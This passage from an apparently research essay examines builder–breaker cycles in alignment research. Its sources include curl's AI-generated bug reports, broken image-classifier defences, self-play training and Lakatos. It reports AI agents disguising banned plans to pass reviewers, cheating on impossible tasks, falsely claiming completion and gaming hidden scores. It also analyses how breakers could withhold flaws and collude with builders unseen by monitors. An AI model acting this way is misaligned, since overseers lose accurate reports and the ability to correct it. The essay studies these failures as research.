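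The evidence that AI builders hide assumptions is partial. In the eight cases where agents disguised a banned plan, they chose their words to get past a reviewer. One agent recognised that its training data did exactly what a sycophancy benchmark tests for, and planned to defend the data as "a generic pressure pattern". But that agent was hiding a broken rule, and none of these studies shows an AI builder hiding an assumption that it knows will make a theory fail. A builder might also not know about the assumption, as Cauchy didn't. Bowkis and colleagues cite research in which language models wrote compelling but false mathematical proofs, and a breaker has to find the gap in such a proof whether or not the model knew the gap was there.

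The evidence that vagueness is used deliberately comes from people. Some of the human debaters in OpenAI's experiments dodged questions and changed what their words meant. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that AI agents' descriptions of their own work always drifted into private jargon during a run. Nothing there suggests that this was a tactic, but jargon could protect a bad proposal as well as deliberate vagueness could. The short papers in the August study made vagueness harder, because an agent had to specify its method before seeing the result, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. A theoretical proposal has no code to compare it with, so a breaker would have to insist on definitions.

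The claim that a builder could win by making a proposal too complex to break rests mostly on argument. The closest thing to evidence is the obfuscated arguments from the debate experiments. In neither Anthropic study did an agent win because its method was too complicated for anyone to test, and a benchmark can score a complicated method as easily as a simple one. The danger is greater when the only test is someone reading the proposal.

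### Errors that survive review

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues gave a general reason to worry about this kind of research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether a result is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. The most dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many of these. For example, researchers have to judge how much they can learn about a powerful AI from a test on a safer model or in an artificial situation.

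Their central argument is that agents trained for human approval learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose some research contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Five obvious errors and 18 subtle ones survive, so 78% of the remaining errors are subtle. The same would be true of research written by people. But suppose training reduces the obvious errors from 100 to ten and has no effect on the subtle ones. An average of 18.5 errors then survive, and 97% of them are subtle. The research has improved slightly, but it looks far better than it is, because reviewers who used to find 97 errors now find about 12.

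This argument alone doesn't show that automated research would contain more errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why errors in automated research would be harder to find. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to check carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Their errors are also likely to be correlated. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe are much weaker evidence if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

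They also cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they include only cases that somebody caught. Nobody can give an example of an error that every reviewer has missed, so the main claim is hard to test on real research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team could have an agent plant errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with an agent's help. The first team would then know which errors the second had missed.

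Chen and colleagues present their setting as comparatively safe because a benchmark, rather than a person who might be fooled, decides whether a method works. But if the argument also applies to automatic checks, winning methods should have flaws that the checks barely miss. The benchmark results provide a partial test of this prediction. The drops in instruction-following fit it, since several were close to the largest the check allowed.

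In another example, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. A check rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. A version passed if the lower end of its confidence interval was no higher than 1.024, and the winner's was exactly 1.024. The version with the highest safety score, more than twice the winner's, failed this check. In a similar run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the winner passed by 0.001. If refusing more raises the safety score, the best of several hundred versions that pass the check is likely to be one that only just passes, even if no agent aims for the limit.

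The hidden benchmarks and audits count against the argument, at least for the ten failures. If the agents' methods had only removed the bad behaviour the visible benchmarks could detect, the models should have done badly on the new tests, and they mostly did well. But the new tests covered the same failures the agents were trying to fix, so they couldn't reveal a failure nobody had thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. In the April study, some shortcuts passed the held-out tests.

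The cheating figure has a similar weakness, because it counts only what the monitor could detect. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, since Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. People can miss cheating too. In another run from *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the researcher thought all the agents had done valuable work. Later questioning of copies of the agents revealed that one had optimised against the hidden score and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row.

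In the builder–breaker game, the breaker is the reviewer. A builder trained against one breaker will learn to avoid the flaws that breaker finds, and may keep the ones it misses. A different breaker could then serve as a hidden benchmark, but only if it finds flaws the first one misses, which a second copy of the same model probably wouldn't.

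## Automated breakers: invalid, trivial and withheld counterexamples

A second breaker helps only if it finds real flaws, and in early 2025 the best language models were bad at this even when a computer could check their answers. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each program, the models had to find an input that would make it fail.

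### Programs that are almost right

Contestants wrote the faulty programs, each for a different problem. Half of the programs passed at least 17 tests before failing one. Sinha and colleagues dropped programs that a model could break with random inputs without reading the code. For each remaining program, they gave a model the problem and the faulty code, and the model wrote a script to print an input. The benchmark checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules, then compared the faulty program's output with that of a correct one.

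| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Programs broken | Programs broken when also shown a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

The gap between solving and breaking is partly due to the choice of programs, since Sinha and colleagues picked ones with mistakes that were hard to find. They also estimated the first column from contest ratings instead of having the models solve the problems. These choices don't explain the last column as easily. There, the models had a correct program and only needed to find an input on which the two programs differ, but they still failed more than 90% of the time.

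How well a model solved problems was also a poor predictor of how well it broke programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve the fewest problems in the table but broke nearly twice as many programs as DeepSeek-V3.

Many of the failures were invalid counterexamples. In one version of the test, Sinha and colleagues told the models to write a slow but simple solution and try random inputs until its output differed from the faulty program's. On average, 35% of attempts ended in an invalid counterexample, and in 86% of those the outputs differed because the model's simple solution was wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 could run a correct solution instead of its own, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

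All these models are long out of date. Newer ones find many more real flaws, and the volunteers who maintain the program curl have had to read the results.

### Five per cent genuine

curl transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars, televisions and perhaps thirty billion other installations. From 2019 the project had a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. It led to 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in payments, according to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

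By July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine, down from more than 15% previously. About 20% were what Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, called "AI slop", meaning AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Someone still had to read each one and work out why it was wrong.

LWN, a Linux news site, describes how Stenberg tried to stop them. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He thought the prospect of a large payment explained why "every report is labeled critical".

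Stenberg also complained about people who submitted reports and argued at length that their finding was a disaster, but rarely wrote a fix. He saw in them an "apparent will to poke holes rather than to help". This is the opposite of the cooperative breaker that Demski wanted.

The project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". But money can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in volume over the same year. Stenberg doesn't know why curl was different.

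### Too many good reports

The number of reports fell after the payments ended, then rose far above the old level. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports that were confirmed in April 2026 back at 15–16% and says nearly all reports showed signs of AI. Soon afterward, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg says reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since that spring.

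Better models are a more likely cause than the end of the bounty, because maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a poll that they were seeing the same thing. Reporters also still receive public credit for each confirmed flaw, so they can benefit from submitting many small findings even without payment.

The usual problem with reports now is that they are accurate but trivial. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws, used it to scan curl's 176,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that the documentation already warns about, and one was an ordinary bug.

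In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The other figures depend on how the maintainers define a vulnerability, and they had recently raised their threshold. Even so, 80% of the scanner's reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of all reports earlier in the year.

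The maintainers can't ignore a breaker that mostly produces trivia, because it may also produce the counterexample that matters most, and someone has to read the rest to find it. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, a memory error that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. Mythos had found no memory errors in May, though the code had changed since then.

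Some of the new reports describe variants of earlier flaws. Stenberg says that whenever the project announces a fix, "an army of AI-using researchers" has models search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. This helps, because an incomplete fix leaves users exposed. Since 26 October 2026, the project has handled minor flaws in public, partly so that more people can spot related problems before a release.

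Other reports combine curl's options in ways nobody is likely to use. Stenberg says the number of combinations is almost infinite, so the project could go on fixing such cases forever. Many reports are also duplicates. etn.se's *New problem* describes maintainers receiving reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

As of May, Stenberg had seen AI tools report only new instances of known kinds of vulnerability. Maintainers can fix each instance of a known kind or make the kind rarer, and curl's developers do both. The September flaw came from a leftover reference to memory that the program had already released. For several years, the developers have been replacing such references with identifiers that the program looks up each time it needs them. This is slightly slower but tolerates undiscovered mistakes better.

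### One more broken defence

Researchers who study image classifiers judge the value of a counterexample more strictly. Someone can often alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. For more than a decade, researchers have published defences against adversarial examples, and others have broken most of those defences.

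*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the record of broken defences. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Anish Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 had the same weakness: they made the classifier's mistakes harder to find without making the classifier more robust. The researchers broke all seven. Identifying the shared weakness was much more useful than breaking seven defences separately, because later builders could check for it themselves.

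Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke another 13 defences. The builders had already tried to break these with attacks meant to suit each defence. No single strategy would have broken all 13, so this time there was no common cause to report. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate such attacks, because each defence needed careful individual treatment.

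*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break 75 implementations of defences, 51 from real research code and 24 from a course that presents defences as simply as possible. To succeed, an agent had to reduce a defended classifier's accuracy to below half its normal level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but fewer of the real defences.

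Much of the difficulty was engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences into a form it could work with, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of a software library. Models have since become much better at handling code, so the 21% probably understates what they could do now. The 21% already shows that researchers can automate some of these breaks, which Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out.

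Each attempt cost about $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At that price a breaker could produce many breaks, but Carlini and colleagues say that academics don't usually consider breaking one more defence a research contribution. Published attacks tend to identify a new way of failing that applies to many defences. The benchmark's creators had to make the same distinction when they chose which defences to include. Dozens of the candidates were versions of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered pictures. An attack on one version would very likely work on the others, so the creators sorted the candidates by hand and included only one or a few of these versions.

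A single break can still matter to anyone about to rely on the defence, but it adds little to what researchers know about why defences fail. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, there is still no satisfactory defence after all these breaks. Adversarial training holds up better than most, but it works poorly with large models, makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against other types of attack.

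### How a breaker could win without helping

A breaker for ELK proposals could cheat more easily than a breaker for programs or classifiers, because a person or another model has to judge each counterexample. It could submit a case that contradicts itself, like Christiano's AI that simulates every atom, and the judge might not notice. It could also resubmit an old case with a superficial change. If the builder has dealt with a thief who puts a picture in front of the camera, the breaker could replace the picture with a mirror and then with a screen.

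Or it could make a claim that nobody can prove or disprove, such as that a reporter has an efficient code for hidden messages. Under the worst-case standard, the builder might then have to give up a sound proposal.

The breaker could also find the general flaw but withhold it. For example, it could defeat a penalty on time, wait for the builder to penalise memory instead, and then defeat that, without giving the general argument against such penalties.

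REFUTE and the reports submitted to curl in 2025 provide plenty of evidence that models submit invalid cases. Neither source establishes intent, because a model can produce the same invalid case by misreading a program or by bluffing. Duplicates are also common, but curl's seem to come mostly from different people whose tools found the same flaw. Stenberg says that AI systems are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and that human reporters are too. Curl's maintainers can, however, settle disputes over this by making a decision.

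None of these cases shows an AI breaker withholding a general flaw. Such withholding would be hard to detect, because a breaker that hides what its counterexamples have in common submits the same counterexamples as one that hasn't noticed. There is reason to expect it, though, because many reward schemes would encourage it.

### One flaw and twenty variants

Suppose a proposal has one flaw, and the breaker knows 20 counterexamples that exploit it. It can submit one per round and earns a point for each valid one. A patch blocks one counterexample, while repairing the root cause blocks all 20. If the breaker explains the flaw with its first counterexample, the builder repairs it and the breaker earns one point. If the breaker instead submits the counterexamples one by one without explanation, it earns 20 points and behaves like the unhelpful teacher in learning theory.

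The builder might work out the root cause along the way. If there is a 10% chance of this after each variant, the breaker can expect

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 8.8 points

which is still almost nine times what it would get for being helpful.

Suppose the breaker instead earns ten points for each new cause and nothing for a variant of an old one. How well this works depends on whether the judge can recognise a variant.

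| Payment rule | Explains the flaw at once | Submits 20 variants singly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per counterexample | 1 | 20 |
| 10 points per new cause, perfect judge | 10 | 10 |
| 10 points per new cause, judge takes 5% of later variants for new causes | 10 | 19.5 |
| The same judge, and 1 point off for each variant the judge recognises | 10 | 1.5 |

With a perfect judge, the breaker gains nothing by either hiding or explaining the flaw, because the first variant already earns the ten points. The judge could hold back the points until someone else has used the breaker's explanation to write a new counterexample. An explanation that only redescribes the first case would fail this test.

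Real judges make mistakes. ARC's contest paid builders if the breaker needed a new counterexample, and ARC was unsure whether some of its own replies counted as new. In the third row, the judge is wrong about one later variant in 20, but the breaker still gains an average of 19 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.5 extra points from the 19 later variants. Renaming variants to look like new causes would raise the judge's error rate and therefore the breaker's score.

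In the last row, each variant the judge recognises loses a point, so submitting variants one at a time is a bad strategy. DARPA's competition also penalised wrong submissions. But the right deduction depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mistook 20% of variants for new causes, each variant would gain two points on average and lose only 0.8, so the deduction would have to exceed 2.5 points to remove the net gain.

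A larger deduction also discourages honest breakers who aren't sure their idea is new. If a failed submission loses one point, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of earning the ten points is above 9%. If it loses 2.5 points, the chance must be above 20%, and some important objections look less promising than that at first. Stenberg had a similar worry about charging people to report flaws in curl. A fee would have been complicated to collect across borders and would have kept out some people with genuine findings. Deducting points from an AI system avoids the collection problem but can still deter breakers with genuine findings.

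### Collusion without communication

The builder's reward also matters. Suppose the builder earns one point for each counterexample blocked and the breaker earns one for each valid counterexample, as in the cake example. If the builder repairs the root cause in the first round, each player earns one point. The result is the same if the breaker explains the flaw and the builder acts on the explanation. If the breaker submits variants without explaining the flaw and the builder patches them one at a time, each player earns 20 points.

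The builder and breaker can keep the cycle going without exchanging messages or knowing how the other is scored. When each is trained on its own score, the builder learns that a narrow patch is usually followed by another counterexample to block, and the breaker learns that an unexplained variant is usually followed by a narrow patch. Each does best by continuing as long as the other does, and a reviewer who searched their messages for a secret agreement would not find one.

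Scoring the builder and breaker as opponents solves only part of this problem. If the builder loses a point for every valid counterexample, it loses 20 points with narrow patches and one with a root-cause repair, so it has a strong incentive to look for the root cause. But the breaker still earns 20 points by keeping the cause hidden, and the builder now also has an incentive to deliberately dispute valid counterexamples.

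Rewarding breaks can even give people a reason to create flaws. While preparing REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues found 21 contest programs (6%) with deliberately inserted code that gave a wrong answer only when the input contained one unlikely number. They suspect that contestants planted these as bait, because Codeforces gives extra points for breaking other people's programs. An accomplice who knew the number could have collected the points immediately, although the data don't show that anyone did. Two AI systems would need some way to share the number, but two copies of the same model might generate the same one independently.

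### When models set each other problems

Experiments in self-play, where a model trains against itself or a copy, suggest what happens when both players learn from their scores. In the usual setup for language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. It looks for hard questions, whereas a breaker looks for flaws in a proposal, but both can be rewarded for material that teaches the other player nothing.

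Proposers often run out of new material. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the proposer stagnated early in training, at about the point where earlier work had found that the solver stopped improving. The system, R-Zero, had no outside check on answers and rewarded the proposer based on how consistent the solver's answers were across repeated attempts at a question. The proposed explanation is that questions in ordinary language have nothing comparable to the rules that verify a move in a game. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) makes a similar point about subjects without an external checker, where proposers tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks and, because they can't measure difficulty, may swing between trivial and impossible ones.

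An outside check doesn't prevent all loss of variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are, in AZR, a system that trains on programming tasks. Entropy fell during training. It stayed higher when the researchers trained only the solver, probably because this put less pressure on the model that the proposer and solver share. Entropy can also fall because a model has learned the right answer, so lower entropy isn't always a bad sign, and AZR's proposer did write harder questions as training went on.

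Researchers have tried several ways to keep proposers varied. Vocabulary dropout randomly makes some words unavailable to the proposer, so it can't keep reusing the same phrasing. A breaker might still submit variants, because putting a mirror in front of the camera and putting a picture there are described in different words but work for the same reason. *R-Diverse* (2026) comes closer to the problem, which it calls "diversity illusion". It uses a memory to penalise the proposer and measures variety by the skills that questions require. It reports sustained improvement on reasoning tasks. The equivalent in a builder–breaker game would be to count the different causes behind the counterexamples, which someone would have to identify first.

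Training failed most drastically when nothing checked the problems themselves. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks on a task where the proposer writes a short Python program and the solver predicts its output. In some combinations, a gate ran each program before the problem could enter the training data. Without the gate, training collapsed and didn't recover, whichever rewards the proposer and solver received. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every answer is a single whole number, to rule out Python's peculiarities as the cause.

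Without the gate, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward depended on correct answers but the solver's came from its own outputs. This suggests that rewarding an AI breaker only for valid counterexamples might not be enough if the builder is rewarded for sounding convincing.

In alignment theory, the gate would probably have to be another model that decides whether each counterexample is coherent and new. If the players' scores depended on its decisions, the players would also learn which invalid cases and renamed variants it accepts.

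## Signs that a cycle has stopped being productive

Some of the cycles described so far recovered from a stall, some never stalled, and some are still going.

| Case | What the patches changed | Were later counterexamples variants? | Did anyone find a cause? | What ended or changed the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK contest | Rewards and penalties for the reporter | Mostly, though some needed a new assumption | Yes, before the contest opened | The contest closed, and the organisers tried explaining the predictor instead |
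| Program verifier | Its list of facts | Yes, each one pass longer | Yes, no fact related x to y | A limit on the numbers in its facts |
| Euler's formula | The definition of a polyhedron | Some, but ring-shaped faces were a new problem | Yes, after more than fifty years | A close reading of Cauchy's proof, helped by Riemann's work |
| Definition of knowledge | The conditions added to true belief | Many, but not the fake barns | For one large family | Zagzebski's recipe, though philosophers still disagree |
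| Debate | The rules for debaters | Early faults differed, and obfuscated arguments survived every rule | Yes, arguments that a few errors can overturn | A measurable condition on arguments, and a proof of what rules can't do |
| Automatic software repair | Code near a crash or failed test | Often, with dozens per flaw | Usually, from a reference fix | Held-out crashing inputs exposed the patches |
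| Weak-to-strong experiments | The scoring system | The tricks looked different but had one cause | Yes, the score could rise without any learning from the weak model | A tight limit on submissions helped |
| Ten alignment failures | The training of a small model | Yes with one benchmark, mostly not with several | Unclear | Several benchmarks at once, and a hidden one |
| curl | Single flaws | Often | For some kinds of flaw | Code that tolerates a whole kind of mistake |
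| Image-classifier defences | Each new defence | For seven of nine in 2018, but not for the 13 in 2020 | For the seven | Nothing yet |

In most of the cycles that improved, someone stopped repairing for a while and examined how the counterexamples worked, or changed what a repair could contain. The number of rounds doesn't distinguish productive cycles from unproductive ones, since geometers and philosophers both spent decades on exceptions. This comparison probably makes recovery look too common, because people tend to write about a cycle once they understand it, and a team that patched for a year and gave up may have published nothing.

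### Ten rounds in the vault

Suppose an alarm monitors the camera feed from the diamond's vault and goes off if the diamond disappears from the picture. A builder improves the alarm over ten rounds. In each round, a third person writes five variants of the counterexample and keeps them secret until the builder finishes the repair.

| Round | Counterexample | Repair | Sealed variants blocked | Causes so far |
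|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thief puts a photograph in front of the camera | A clock stands beside the diamond | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| 2 | The thief plays yesterday's video, started at the right time | The clock also shows the date | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| 3 | The camera loses power and the alarm stays silent | The alarm goes off if the picture stops | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| 4 | The thief edits the date in the video | A second camera films from the side | 0 of 5 | 2 |
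| 5 | The thief edits two videos | A third camera films from above | 1 of 5 | 2 |
| 6 | The thief leaves a glass copy | The alarm checks how the stone sparkles | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| 7 | The copy is a crystal that sparkles like diamond | The alarm checks the colour | 1 of 5 | 2 |
| 8 | The thief leaves a smaller, cheaper diamond | The alarm checks the size | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| 9 | The alarm's computer crashes and the alarm stays silent | A second computer takes over | 2 of 5 | 2 |
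| 10 | The thief leaves a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size and colour | The alarm checks for the original's tiny flaws | 0 of 5 | 2 |

The ten counterexamples have only two causes. In rounds 3 and 9, a lack of information is treated as a good sign. In the other eight, a thief can make the picture look right without leaving the diamond there. No new cause has appeared since round 3, while counterexamples and repairs have kept accumulating. The builder could truthfully report ten successful repairs, but together they blocked only 7 of the 50 sealed variants.

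*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a program called cxxfilt. The fuzzers had counted these crashes as "unique" because the program took a slightly different path to each. The researchers ran every input on 812 versions of the program and noted which code change stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped nearly all the crashes. One of the two fuzzers found far more "unique" crashes than the other, but the difference in the number of bugs they found wasn't statistically significant.

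Their rule is that two crashes have the same cause if one fix stops both and is no larger than necessary. In the vault example, a sealed case that sets off the alarm when opened would stop all eight thefts, so they share a cause. The limit on the fix's size is needed because emptying the vault would also stop every theft, which would make all ten rounds seem to share one cause.

People can still disagree about how to divide causes. Someone might separate fake pictures from fake stones and count three causes in the log, with no new one after round 6. It helps if two people sort the counterexamples independently and report how often they agree. Judgements can also drift. The Alignment Research Center admitted that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the first and second halves of its contest.

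Sorting by superficial resemblance can split one bug across many groups and put different bugs in the same group. When the researchers grouped the cxxfilt crashes by the three innermost functions running at the time, they got 595 groups for nine bugs. About 16% of the groups matched more than one bug, so keeping only one crash per group could have lost a bug altogether. A language model that sorts counterexamples by their wording could easily make the same errors.

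A lack of new ideas from the builder is weaker evidence of a stall. Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' training methods into families and found that variety declined only slightly while scores kept rising.

### What to record in each round

The earliest sign of a stall is usually a break that needs no new idea. In the vault example, anyone who had seen round 4 could have written the round 5 break. One way to test for this is to give the last counterexample and its patch to someone who hasn't seen the breaker's reply, and allow them ten minutes to break the patch. If they usually succeed, the breaker isn't adding much.

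The breaker had to do much more to counter a proposal by Sam Marks in the Alignment Research Center's contest. Marks considered a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once it goes up between two frames, people can't see it happen, so the human simulator suddenly changes its answer although the attempt has barely changed. Marks proposed penalising such jumps. No variation on the thief's trick would have led to the breaker's reply, which was that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the predictor's internal state but describes a very different world.

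An easy break can still be useful. In Lakatos's classroom, the pupil's second objection to removing triangles closely resembled the first, but it pushed the teacher to a true claim. An automated breaker could also disguise an old idea by adding a detail, such as giving the thief with the photograph an accomplice at the camera factory. Removing the accomplice reveals the old idea, because the case works just as well without one.

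Testing a repair on sealed variants of its counterexample, which the builder hasn't seen, shows whether it works beyond that one case. Ten variants are enough to expose a bad patch, since a repair that misses a quarter of all variants has only about a 6% chance of blocking ten independent ones. But a good repair can fail for a new reason, as cut-and-choose did with the sugar figurine, so the log should include the cause of each failure. A builder could also pass the test by flagging every case, so some of the sealed cases should be ordinary ones with nothing to flag. If the builder and the writer of the variants are copies of one model, the builder may be able to guess the variants.

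The builder can record how many cases each exception covers besides the one that prompted it. If the list of exceptions keeps growing and these counts stay near zero, the builder is memorising counterexamples. Some subjects are irregular, though. No deeper rule turns "go" into "went", so a rule for the English past tense needs a list. A builder can also hide the list in a word. "The alarm goes off unless the picture is authentic" lists no exceptions, but a definition of "authentic" would have to contain most of the log. Replacing such terms with their definitions before counting a rule's words removes the advantage of hiding the list.

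Assumptions can accumulate even when each addition is reasonable. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends making as few as possible, because each is another way for the plan to fail. Five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely have a 77% chance of all being true, and ten have a 60% chance. The list also grows when a builder writes down an assumption the argument already required, which is an improvement. The log should therefore include whether the previous version also needed each new assumption.

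In a footnote, Demski defines a safety margin as the number of assumptions that can fail while the conclusion still holds. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair, the margin is one. An AI builder could inflate this number by adding weak arguments. Demski's example is a paper that claims a margin of six although none of its arguments is conclusive.

Every few rounds, someone should also try to explain all the failures so far in two or three sentences. "No news counts as good news" is a useful explanation because it suggests a counterexample that nobody has used yet, a thief who cuts the alarm's wire. The failures may not share a single explanation, as with the 13 image-classifier defences, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the cycle has stalled. An AI could offer an explanation that fits anything, such as "the proposal relied on something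 that wasn't always true". Asking for a case that the explanation rules out would expose this.

All these signs come from cases with known outcomes, so they can be expected to fit those cases. Their fit is too little evidence to justify a fixed threshold, such as stopping after five rounds without a new cause.

### Lakatos's test

After his work on Euler's formula, Lakatos asked how to tell good repairs from bad ones in science generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a hard core that researchers agree not to give up. When a prediction fails, researchers may change the auxiliary assumptions around that core. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and looks for another body pulling on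 the planet.

Lakatos did not object to protecting a theory from counterexamples. He called a research programme progressive if each new version of its theory predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail. In a passage reprinted in *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory only if it leads to "the discovery of novel facts". One of his favourite examples is the comet whose return Edmond Halley predicted from Newton's theory. He thought Marxists had only explained their failed predictions after the event.

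If "novel" strictly means previously unknown, Einstein's general theory of relativity gets no credit for explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades and Newton's theory couldn't explain. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed counting a known fact as novel if the programme wasn't designed to explain it and no rival predicts it. This is very close to a held-out test. By Zahar's rule, the teacher's condition that a surface can be flattened deserves credit for excluding the hollow cube, because he wrote it for the picture frame, but most of the repairs in the vault deserve no credit.

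Philosophers and mathematicians don't make empirical predictions, so Lakatos judged their work by how its problems changed. He thought that Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of scientific evidence had degenerated even though Carnap kept solving problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap began by asking how facts support theories and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos wrote that in extreme cases, researchers work only on problems they have created themselves.

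Part of the ELK contest fits this description, since the builders' own proposal created the problem of the reporter's hidden messages. Lakatos allows a shift to a new problem if it is more interesting than the old one, which is debatable here.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that the test for degenerating research programmes is no help while research is going on. Requiring researchers to abandon degenerating programmes would end some that would have recovered, but if researchers may carry on regardless, the test hardly restricts them. Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not advice, and asked only that researchers admit their programme's failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma as still unsolved.

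Feyerabend's worry that a degenerating research programme might later recover was realistic. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers couldn't detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. In 1974, Lakatos's student Urbach argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the programme attributing IQ differences between groups to environment was degenerating. In 1987, Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations, which heredity couldn't explain.

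The objection is weaker in a builder–breaker game because rounds are short. Before making a repair, the builder can name another case that the repair should handle, and the breaker can check that case in the next round. This tests only the repair, so the group still can't be sure whether to abandon the whole line of proposals. A sensible group might put less effort into a degenerating line without dropping it.

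### How many causes are left?

Ecologists use the counts from a survey to estimate how many species they missed, and a similar estimate is possible for causes. Suppose independent testers submit 40 counterexamples to a proposal. Two causes account for 28 of them, three causes appear twice each, and six appear once each. If f₁ is the number of causes seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the Chao1 estimate of the number nobody has seen is

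f₁² / (2f₂) = 6² / (2 × 3) = 6

To see why, suppose all the rare causes are equally likely, and each turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. The number seen once should then be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice about λ/2 times the number seen once. Here six causes were seen once and three were seen twice, so λ is 1 and about six causes remain unseen. If some causes are rarer than others, more than six are probably missing. The formula therefore estimates a lower bound, as *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains.

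The estimate is rough with such small numbers. *Deriving the Chao1 estimator for species richness* multiplies the estimate by (n − 1)/n for n observations, which gives 5.85. A bias-corrected version is f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 3.75. It comes from *Chao*, in the documentation for mothur, a program for studying microbes.

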